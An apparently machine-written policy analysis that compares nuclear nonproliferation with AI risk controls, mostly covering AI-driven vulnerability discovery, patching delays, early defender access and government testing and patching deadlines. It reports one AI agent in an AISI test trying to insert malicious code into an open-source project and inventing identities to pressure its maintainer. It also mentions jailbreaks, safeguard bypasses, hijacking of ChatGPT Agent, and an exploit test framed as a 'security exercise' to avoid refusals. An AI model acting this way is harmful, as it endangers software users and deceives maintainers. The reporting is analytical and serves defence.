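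The absence of a terrorist nuclear attack is even weaker evidence of the programme's effect. There might have been no attack even without the programme, since a group that stole enough uranium would still have had to build a working bomb. A small reduction in the risk could still justify the cost. If a nuclear attack on a city would cause $1 trillion in damage, a programme costing $8 billion would pay for itself by reducing the chance of one by 0.8 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the decision to fund the programme has to rest on whether the sites were vulnerable and whether the repairs worked.

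### Comparing the two

Supplier controls can give diplomacy more time, but it is hard to say how much. Successful nuclear weapons projects took ten years longer after 1970 than before, but Hymans attributes most of that to bad management. Nunn-Lugar, by contrast, removed some of the danger outright, and quickly, since three countries gave up their warheads within five years.

Supplier controls cost governments little in lost trade. According to Reitmann, export controls of all kinds covered 2 per cent of the European Union's exports in 2022 and blocked 0.04 per cent. The diplomacy behind the controls can cost more, as when France wanted compensation. Nunn-Lugar cost far more in public money, and some of that money was wasted. The Pentagon spent about $95 million on a plant in Siberia to dispose of rocket fuel, then learned that Russia had used the fuel for space launches.

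Supplier controls require the cooperation of other suppliers but not the target's consent. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group now share less information because they distrust each other, which makes it easier for a buyer to find a willing supplier. Nunn-Lugar needed the consent of the country that held the weapons. Russia let the main agreement expire in 2013, and most of the remaining nuclear security work there ended after Russia annexed Crimea.

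The missile silos destroyed under Nunn-Lugar stay destroyed whatever happens to relations between the United States and Russia, but the fences and detectors last only as long as someone maintains them, which has been Russia's responsibility since the cooperation ended. The supplier controls have lasted 50 years, though Kemp's study suggests they now restrain fewer countries than they once did.

### AI chips as the new uranium

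Hendrycks and colleagues call uranium "the linchpin of atomic power" and say AI chips play a similar role. Toner replies that a given AI capability needs fewer and fewer chips over time, whereas nuclear technology "has not progressed in this way".

Kemp's evidence weakens that contrast, because the plant needed to enrich uranium shrank greatly. But a simple bomb still needs tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so inspectors can keep looking for roughly the same amount. A dangerous AI model has no comparable fixed compute requirement.

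Chips also differ from uranium in that they can be reused to train one model after another. A stolen batch of uranium makes only a limited number of bombs, because each bomb uses up its material. However, smuggled chips are a smaller problem than smuggled uranium if each buyer has only a few of them.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that AI controls would need rebuilding every few years, unlike the nuclear regime. This slightly overstates the nuclear regime's stability, since its members added dual-use controls in 1992 and a rule for unlisted goods in 2004 to close gaps in the earlier rules. Still, the US chip rules have changed far more often.

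The nuclear comparison fits risks from the most capable AI models better, because controls on very large chip clusters may slow the training of those models, just as supplier controls still limit the spread of the best centrifuges.

The effect of export controls also depends on which countries cooperate. The Soviet Union helped the United States run the nuclear supplier controls because both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. US chip controls are aimed at China, which has a strong incentive to undermine them. On Gheorghe's theory, a joint US-Chinese effort to keep dangerous models from terrorists, as Hendrycks et al. propose, would have a better chance. But the political pressure that worked on South Korea would not work on a criminal gang, which has no reactor deals or alliances to lose.

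The closest AI counterpart to Nunn-Lugar is helping developers, perhaps even in rival countries, protect their unpublished model weights from theft. The help would have to come before a leak, because nobody can take back leaked weights the way the United States removed uranium from Kazakhstan.

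## Early access for defenders: Project Glasswing and the race to patch

Defenders can also prepare before attackers get a dangerous new model. To help them do so, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. By November, Anthropic's models had also found almost 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software. The programmers who maintain that software, often as volunteers, had patched 629 of them.

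### Who got early access

Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, because one repair could protect many users. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The enlarged programme still reached only a tiny share of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic said would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

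The partners' head start was short. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, to the general public. A week earlier the company had predicted that many other AI companies would have such models within six to 12 months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and published its weights two weeks later, so the first partners had less than five months before anyone could download a model that builds complete exploits on its own.

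Anthropic may not have kept outsiders away even for that long. According to Techzine, members of an online group showed Bloomberg evidence that they had got into Mythos Preview by guessing where it was hosted. They said they wanted to play with new models, not cause damage.

Other developers have similar schemes. OpenAI runs Daybreak, and Z.ai let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, as Axios reported. In October Anthropic added three levels of access for vetted security teams. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for teams with the lowest level of access, which is for work such as analysing malicious software. They blocked none for teams at the next level, who may also stage authorised attacks. At that level,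 protection against misuse depends almost entirely on how well Anthropic checks its applicants.

### What was new about Mythos Preview

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, looks at these two skills separately.

To measure exploit building, Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models roughly equal, but they relied on results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models were close to the maximum score.

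The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the partners were also searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that several AI tools had already checked. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than those tools.

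Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this kind of work was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Later figures cast some doubt on its judgement of severity. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, looked at open-source flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Claude put 91.5 per cent of them in the top two classes of severity, while the maintainers put only 51.3 per cent there.

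If the model's main advance was in building exploits, Anthropic had a good reason to keep it from attackers. Defenders without access would also have lost less than the publicity suggested, because they could already find many flaws with public models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that business customers used one such model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

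### From a possible flaw to a patch

The best public figures are for open-source software, where Anthropic does the searching itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on an online dashboard:

| Step | Flaws, as of 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
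| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Patch installed by most users | Unknown |

The first delay is human review. Six security firms reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. They can't keep up, so about 28,000 possible flaws have had neither an outside review nor a report.

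After the firms confirm the flaws, many wait again before being reported, which Anthropic attributes to limited capacity. Until then, the maintainers don't know about these flaws and can't fix them. Anthropic's list of unreported flaws would also be valuable to anyone who stole it, and more so as it grows.

The last delay is in the work of the maintainers, who had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. This figure understates their speed a little because many of the reports were new. By Garrity's count, only about 2,500 flaws had reached maintainers by early September, roughly half of the November total. Even if all 629 patches were for those older flaws, maintainers had fixed only a quarter of them after two months or more.

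Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic said at the time that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out unpatched flaws, and maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher about the project. It finds only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of flaws that the company has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as little more than a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders confirm later that Anthropic already knew about the flaw, without showing attackers what it is. Some details stay hidden until a deadline passes, which may explain part of the difference between 217 fixes and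 629.

VulnCheck calls it a "staggering failure" that 217 of 37,966 possible flaws have been fixed, but maintainers never heard about most of those flaws, so patching is the wrong step to blame. VulnCheck has better grounds for doubting Anthropic's figure that 94 per cent of the reviewed flaws were real. That figure reflects the security firms' judgement and includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or don't consider worth fixing. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. The service leaves more of the checking to maintainers, so its reports may be worse than those the firms review.

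Large companies can move faster because they employ people to fix their own code. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview, compared with 22 found by an earlier model and fixed in Firefox 148. In October, Anthropic said that Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, not counting those from Anthropic's own searches of open-source code. It based this figure on a survey of some partners and expected the full impact to be at least five times higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch in their own products. Critics who look only at open-source patches may therefore miss most of the benefit, but the public has to rely on Anthropic's account of the rest.

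### From a patch to users' computers

A patch protects only those who install it. It can even help attackers target those who haven't, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what the developers fixed.

Turning a security fix into a working exploit used to take scarce experts weeks. The security firm Mandiant found in 2020 that 16 of 25 publicly known flaws had taken a month or more to exploit. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much faster Mythos Preview could do it. They gave it 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and it built working exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours. It also built eight exploits from 21 Windows fixes without source code, at an average cost of about $2,000. The researchers work for Anthropic, and their tests left out an attacker's other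 tasks, such as finding victims and avoiding detection.

Firefox and Windows are among the easier programs to keep up to date. Even so, the Firefox fixes had been public for a median of 19 days before a new version of the browser included them. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of an organisation's computers, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11. Many organisations take weeks or months to install a patch. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), they often have to test it first in case it crashes their systems, and many patches require downtime.

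Organisations often save effort by installing the most urgent patches first. But Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. It turned one of the lowest-rated flaws into a full exploit. An organisation that relies on such ratings may now leave dangerous flaws until last.

Attackers can already exploit a flaw within a day of its disclosure. Digital Today reports an attack through Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after a flaw was disclosed, and another through a program called Marimo in under ten hours.

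Software companies and researchers are changing their schedules in response. Mozilla now ships small Firefox updates about once a week instead of once a month. Researchers who find a flaw have usually given the developer 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* that Google's team of flaw hunters will cut its limit to 30 days in 2028. A shorter limit puts more pressure on companies that delay repairs. But where volunteer developers already have more reports than they can handle, attackers could read about a flaw before a patch exists.

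### The Firefox experiment

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether people without access to Mythos could exploit this delay (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The team gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, including security fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet shipped. The model had up to 48 hours per version to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything.

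GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The team presented the work as a security exercise and met no refusals.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment. That is about $17,000 for each of the six versions, which a well-funded criminal gang could still afford. An attacker could also reuse the preparation for later versions.

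GLM-5.3's perfect score doesn't show that it is better than Mythos Preview, which built exploits for eight of 18 fixes, because the tests differed. Xiao and colleagues tested each fix separately, whereas Epoch AI's team required only one successful attack per version and let the model choose among the available fixes. A real attacker would work the same way, so a release with many security fixes gives attackers more to choose from. A successful search for flaws can therefore temporarily increase the danger to people who update late.

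Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing, though Ament and colleagues warn that a better model or better instructions might succeed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed a second flaw. The team reported it and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make the next attack harder.

Weekly updates don't fully solve the problem. If a fix waits seven days for the next release and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, every user is exposed for up to five days, and those who delay updating are exposed for longer. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This is harder for open-source projects, which normally develop their code in public. It may not be enough for closed programs either, since Mythos Preview could work out what fixes in Windows had changed without seeing the source code.

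### Patching in a hurry

An emergency in October showed how disruptive the race can be even without a major attack. Researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, the programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, and reported two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

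By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Fast patching may have prevented it, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit on real websites than people feared. The defenders found the flaws with models from Anthropic's competitors, so finding flaws with AI no longer depends on one company's early access.

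Hurried patches can also break systems. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, while a network fault at the aviation regulator grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. The director of national intelligence attributed only the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That case shows why a hospital or power company might want to test a patch before installing it.

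Some weaknesses take much longer to repair because they are in a mathematical method that many programs share. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027. Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was real and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Secrecy gives everyone time to switch,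 but organisations can't yet tell which of their systems to replace first. The secret may not last long, since two companies found weaknesses independently and a third could too.

### Organisations left behind

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone argue that debates about AI and cybersecurity focus too much on well-equipped companies. Most organisations can't rewrite their software or prove mathematically that it is safe. Their paper is about "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly.

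Neglecting security may have been a reasonable choice for some of these organisations. Skilled attackers had limited time and spent it on richer targets, so a small firm could save money on defence and usually avoid being attacked. AI changes this by making each attack cheaper. An attack that would bring in $5,000 from a small clinic is not worth $10,000 of expert labour, but it becomes profitable if AI cuts that cost to $1,000.

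Murphy and Stone add that catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough, because AI also lets attackers exploit flaws sooner. A clinic that learned to patch as quickly as a good bank does now could still be too slow. The results with Firefox and Windows fixes support this part of their argument, which they made before Mythos Preview existed.

Glasswing can indirectly help organisations that have no security team. A clinic, for example, benefits from a safer browser if the browser updates itself. This is the best argument for giving early access to a few hundred major suppliers instead of trying to reach every user.

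Early access works less well for equipment that doesn't update automatically. Xiao and colleagues name industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected gadgets as especially hard to patch. Some can stop only during fixed maintenance periods, and others depend on a manufacturer to supply new software. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, finding more flaws in its products helps attackers more than owners. The owner then needs money for a replacement, or someone to disconnect the device from the internet. Anthropic recommends basic protections that don't depend on any one patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs.

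### Effects on attacks and losses

Early access clearly changed how many flaws some organisations found and fixed. There is very little evidence on whether it reduced successful attacks.

The most concrete example involves stopping fraud rather than patching software. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account. The bank might have stopped it anyway, and one case can't show how much fraud the model prevents overall.

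VulnCheck has tracked 442 published flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, and attackers are known to have used only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws weren't very useful to attackers. But users may have installed the patches in time, or other attacks may have gone unnoticed. Criminals also don't need most new flaws as long as older ones still work. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to know how many vulnerable systems remained and how often attackers tried to get into them.

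A patch's value also depends on whether an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. Some indirect evidence suggests that others find the same flaws. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and by November Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 as duplicates. Some of these duplicates may be repeat finds by its own models. But if many came from outside researchers, attackers could have found them too, so both the patches and the delays in reporting would matter more.

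For open-source software, the head start was too short for the available staff. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, most of the possible flaws Anthropic had found were still unreported, and about a week later only 421 had been patched. More money for reviewers and maintainers would probably have protected more users during those months than access for another 150 organisations. Even a few months helped companies like Mozilla, which fixed hundreds of flaws within weeks.

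A better test would compare break-ins and losses at similar organisations with and without access. Researchers could partly do this by comparing the group that joined the programme in April with the group that joined in June, over the weeks in between. However, those weeks were few, and Anthropic had picked the first group for its importance. Researchers would also need to know how quickly customers installed the partners' patches, which the partners could measure for products that update automatically. Insurers and national cyber agencies may have some of the data on losses.

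## Public institutions: AI security institutes and patching deadlines

Anthropic chose which defenders got early access to Mythos Preview. Governments can help organisations that no AI company would pick as a partner, and can sometimes order them to act. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models and tells companies and officials what it finds, but it has no power to give orders. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads civilian cyber defence in the United States, can require government departments to fix particular flaws by a set date.

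### What the institutes can and can't do

AISI belongs to the British government's science and technology department. In 2025 it reported having about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI, its American counterpart, is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It started with far less money, as Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. Both began in 2023 as AI safety institutes and took their present names in 2025, when their governments wanted more emphasis on threats such as hacking and biological weapons.

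Anyone can test a model once its weights are public, as UK AISI and CAISI jointly did with Kimi K3. The developer of an unreleased closed model decides whether to give the institutes access, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. The institutes report faults privately, and the developer chooses what to fix. Neither institute can require a developer to submit a model, delay its release or fix its faults. Anthropic, for example, reportedly declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI before releasing it.

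This dependence also gives an institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. A regulator with a legal right of access could be blunter with them, but they might then tell it less.

### The Zero Energy test

Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated networks (which it calls cyber ranges), imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it contains no deliberate way through, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

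AISI tested three OpenAI models on it, all without their usual cyber safeguards:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Many headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is strong evidence that it can reliably succeed against this network. If its true success rate were below 78 per cent, the chance of twelve straight successes would be less than 5 per cent. But the runs can't show how often it would succeed against a different network.

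According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI was particularly struck by how the two Astra models got in. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do in its ranges before.

The network had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test didn't measure whether a model can avoid detection. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network has fewer ways in but is easier to navigate. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The next version will test breaking in separately from moving around the network.

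Thesis9 also notes that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. The models solved it the first time it was used. Zero Energy can still show whether newer models are faster or cheaper, and AISI plans to test other developers' models on it. But once every leading model succeeds every time, AISI will need a harder network to measure further progress. An institute therefore has to spend much of its budget replacing its tests.

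### From a test result to a decision

According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. OpenAI published its own safety assessment on 17 November and rated the model's cyber risk "Critical", the highest level on its scale. AISI announced its results on 1 December, so its public warning came after customers had the model, though OpenAI could use the findings earlier.

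OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards than the tested version, and with extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access. OpenAI didn't say that AISI's test was the reason. Its own staff had also rated the model as critical, so it might have taken the same precautions without the test.

Two cases reported in September 2025 show more clearly that testing can change a safeguard. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but CAISI's testers combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI model and could then take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported that the two institutes had found a universal jailbreak,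 and that it had redesigned part of its safeguards as a result.

Both companies benefit from looking cooperative, and they chose which cases to describe. But the ChatGPT Agent case provides some evidence of what would have happened without CAISI, because OpenAI's engineers had seen the flaws and misjudged them. Later company documents are less specific. For example, OpenAI credits part of GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks to "internal and external" testing and repair, a phrase that could cover many testers.

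Testing doesn't catch everything. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, but Amazon's researchers got around them within days. Testing can also create risks. In one AISI test with internet access, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI kept Zero Energy disconnected from the internet.

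It is harder to trace a government decision to a particular test. The best recent example is the NCSC's advice, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on the same day as the Zero Energy results. The agency told organisations to reassess their risks, connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. AISI had also given basic security advice after testing Mythos Preview in April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

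This kind of advice costs little to publish and is available to everyone, but no one has to follow it. A hospital that takes weeks to install a patch won't start installing patches within hours because a blog post recommends it. The test might help its security manager argue for more money, but nobody measures that effect.

### Deadlines for flaws that attackers already use

CISA can go further with US civilian government systems. In November 2021 it issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which set up a public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers are already using) and required civilian federal agencies to fix each one by a set date (CISA (2021)). MeriTalk reported that agencies at first had six months to fix flaws with identification numbers from before 2021 and two weeks to fix newer ones. CISA urged everyone else to use the catalogue too, but could not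 require it.

The directive tries to make agencies first fix the flaws that attackers are exploiting. Researchers disclose tens of thousands of flaws a year, and attackers use only a small share of them. An agency that patches in order of theoretical severity can spend months on flaws that no one is exploiting.

In 2023 CISA reported that agencies repaired catalogued flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster if the affected system was open to the internet. The share of catalogued flaws left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 per cent at federal agencies and by 31 per cent among local governments and infrastructure operators, which the directive doesn't bind.

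The comparison between federal agencies and others is more useful than the 72 per cent figure alone, because it allows for things that made everyone patch faster, such as better software and more publicity about attacks. But it may overstate the directive's effect, because federal agencies also had more money than many local governments and had other federal security orders to follow. It may also understate the effect, because local governments could use the same free catalogue, and some of their improvement may be due to the directive.

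Comparing catalogued flaws with others has a different problem, because CISA lists flaws that attackers are already using, and many organisations would hurry to patch those even if CISA had never listed them.

In a wider comparison in 2024, Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security by scanning the internet, found that half of the catalogued flaws it tracked were fixed within 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Federal agencies were more than 50 per cent more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines. Bitsight can see only systems visible from outside, and it too compared agencies with organisations that differ from them in many ways. Still, its data come from outside the government and support the same conclusion as CISA's.

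More recent figures suggest that the catalogue has much less effect where it isn't compulsory. *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026) cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the catalogued flaws in the past year and that the median repair time rose from 32 to 43 days. Heaton gives no separate figure for federal agencies, so these numbers can't show whether the deadlines still work. The median may also have risen because security teams had more flaws to fix, or harder ones, rather than because they worked more slowly.

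### From faster repairs to fewer break-ins

A patching deadline works only for software that an agency knows it has, so an agency can meet most deadlines and still suffer a break-in through a flaw it missed. In late 2022, several groups of hackers got into a federal agency's web server through a 2019 flaw in a program called Telerik. The flaw was in the catalogue, and the deadline for patching it had passed about six months earlier. The agency's scanner could recognise the flaw, but the program was in a folder that the scanner didn't normally check.

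Federal incident counts don't show a clear benefit from patching deadlines. Agencies reported 32,211 incidents in the 2023 fiscal year, about 10 per cent more than the year before. But the largest category was employees breaking rules on how to use government systems, which patching doesn't affect, and agencies report more incidents when their monitoring improves. A more useful measure would compare break-ins through catalogued flaws at federal agencies and at similar organisations, before and after 2021. No such comparison seems to be public.

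There is indirect evidence that the directive addresses the right problem. In September 2026, the NCSC saw software makers issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Officials still saw no corresponding rise in exploitation in early November (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). By 24 November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, and none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

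These statements are compatible, since hackers may be using AI for attacks they would once have made by hand. If AI mostly helps them exploit known flaws faster, then fixing those flaws protects an organisation whichever model the attacker has.

### Three days instead of two weeks

In June 2026, partly because hackers were using AI, CISA replaced its patching deadlines, which had been between 14 and 21 days for most catalogued flaws. Agencies now have three calendar days to deal with the most dangerous flaws, according to *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026). If they can't install a patch in time, they can disable the software or disconnect it from the internet.

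The new directive, BOD 26-04, sorts flaws by risk instead of treating them all equally (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). Agencies ask whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it would give them full control. A catalogued flaw in an internet-facing system gets the three-day limit if attackers can either automate the attack or take full control. Others get 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). Agencies were given 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to adopt the whole system, so there are no results yet.

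A three-day patching deadline is a big improvement on two weeks, but GLM-5.3 built its fastest Firefox exploit in 12 hours. The catalogue's deadline also starts only after CISA learns that someone is already using a flaw, so even a shorter deadline wouldn't protect the first victims.

CISA is trying to enforce the new patching rules with fewer people. Its staff fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during 2025, and the Trump administration asked Congress to cut its budget of nearly $3 billion by almost $500 million for fiscal year 2026. Agencies patch their own systems, so the cuts may not slow patching directly. But CISA needs staff to identify which flaws attackers are using, scan agencies' systems and help agencies that fall behind. If patching takes longer in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the new rules or the smaller staff are responsible.

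### Whether countries with more capacity suffer less

The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre at the University of Oxford rates a country's cybersecurity policy, culture, education, laws and technical standards, each on a five-stage scale from "start-up" to "dynamic". In 2021 Sadie Creese and colleagues analysed such assessments from 73 countries. Most countries scored low. Those with more capacity had better outcomes, even after the researchers accounted for other national characteristics such as wealth and internet use.

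Wealth is the main difficulty in estimating the effect of capacity, because rich countries can afford both cyber agencies and newer computers with licensed, automatically updated software. Suppose 10 per cent of computers in rich countries have malware, compared with 30 per cent in poor ones, and the rich countries are two stages higher on the capacity scale. Each stage then seems to lower the infection rate by 10 percentage points. But if newer computers alone would have lowered the rich countries' rate to 15 per cent, capacity accounts for only five of the 20 points, or 2.5 per stage.

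Statisticians deal with this by estimating an equation such as

harm = a + b × capacity + c × wealth

where b is the effect of capacity among countries that are equally wealthy. If they leave wealth out, b also picks up some of its effect. Including it helps, but capacity and wealth rise together so closely that b depends on the few countries that are unusually strong or weak for their income. National income is also a rough measure of what matters here, such as the age of a country's computers.

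Harm can also lead to greater capacity. The United States gave Costa Rica $25 million to strengthen its cyber defences after the ransomware attacks of 2022. A survey the following year might have found growing capacity in a country that had just suffered severe harm.

The Oxford research is some evidence that capacity helps, but it can't show how much a particular agency or programme achieves. Assessing the same countries every few years would be more informative, especially if some received funding earlier than others for reasons unrelated to how many attacks they faced.

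### The sums compared with export controls

Public spending on either approach is modest next to the private costs of the chip controls.

| Item | Approximate cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million a year, or about $88 million | All its research and testing |
| CAISI's predecessor | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Setting up and running the institute |
| CISA | Nearly $3 billion a year before the cuts | Cyber and physical security of many kinds |
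| BIS | $191 million in 2024 | All dual-use export controls, not only those on chips |
| Nvidia's H20 charge | $4.5 billion, once | Chips and commitments it could no longer use |

Nvidia's single charge was about 50 times AISI's annual budget. But the chip controls are mainly meant to hold back a rival's armed forces, which AISI can't do, so the difference in cost doesn't make AISI the better investment. The charge also fell on Nvidia's shareholders rather than the public budget, which is one reason governments find export controls easy to adopt. CISA's budget similarly leaves out some of the cost of patching deadlines, such as overtime and interrupted services at the agencies that have to meet them.

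AISI, at least, could justify its budget with a small benefit. In 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, at an estimated cost to the British economy of £1.9 billion. AISI would cover its annual budget if it reduced the yearly chance of one such attack by about 3.5 percentage points. No one can show that it does, and warnings alone probably wouldn't be enough. In November the NCSC blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and called for urgent investment in resilience (NCSC's *Cyber chief*). The organisations would have to pay for most of that themselves and replace their old systems, which neither AISI nor the NCSC can do for them.

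## Biological weapons risk: export lists, DNA order screening and countermeasures

Someone who gets advice from an AI model on a biological attack still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, which a hacker does not. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that governments can intervene at these later steps without tightly controlling AI development. How well this works depends on how much AI helps with the laboratory work and on whether anyone checks orders for the materials.

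### How much AI helps beginners

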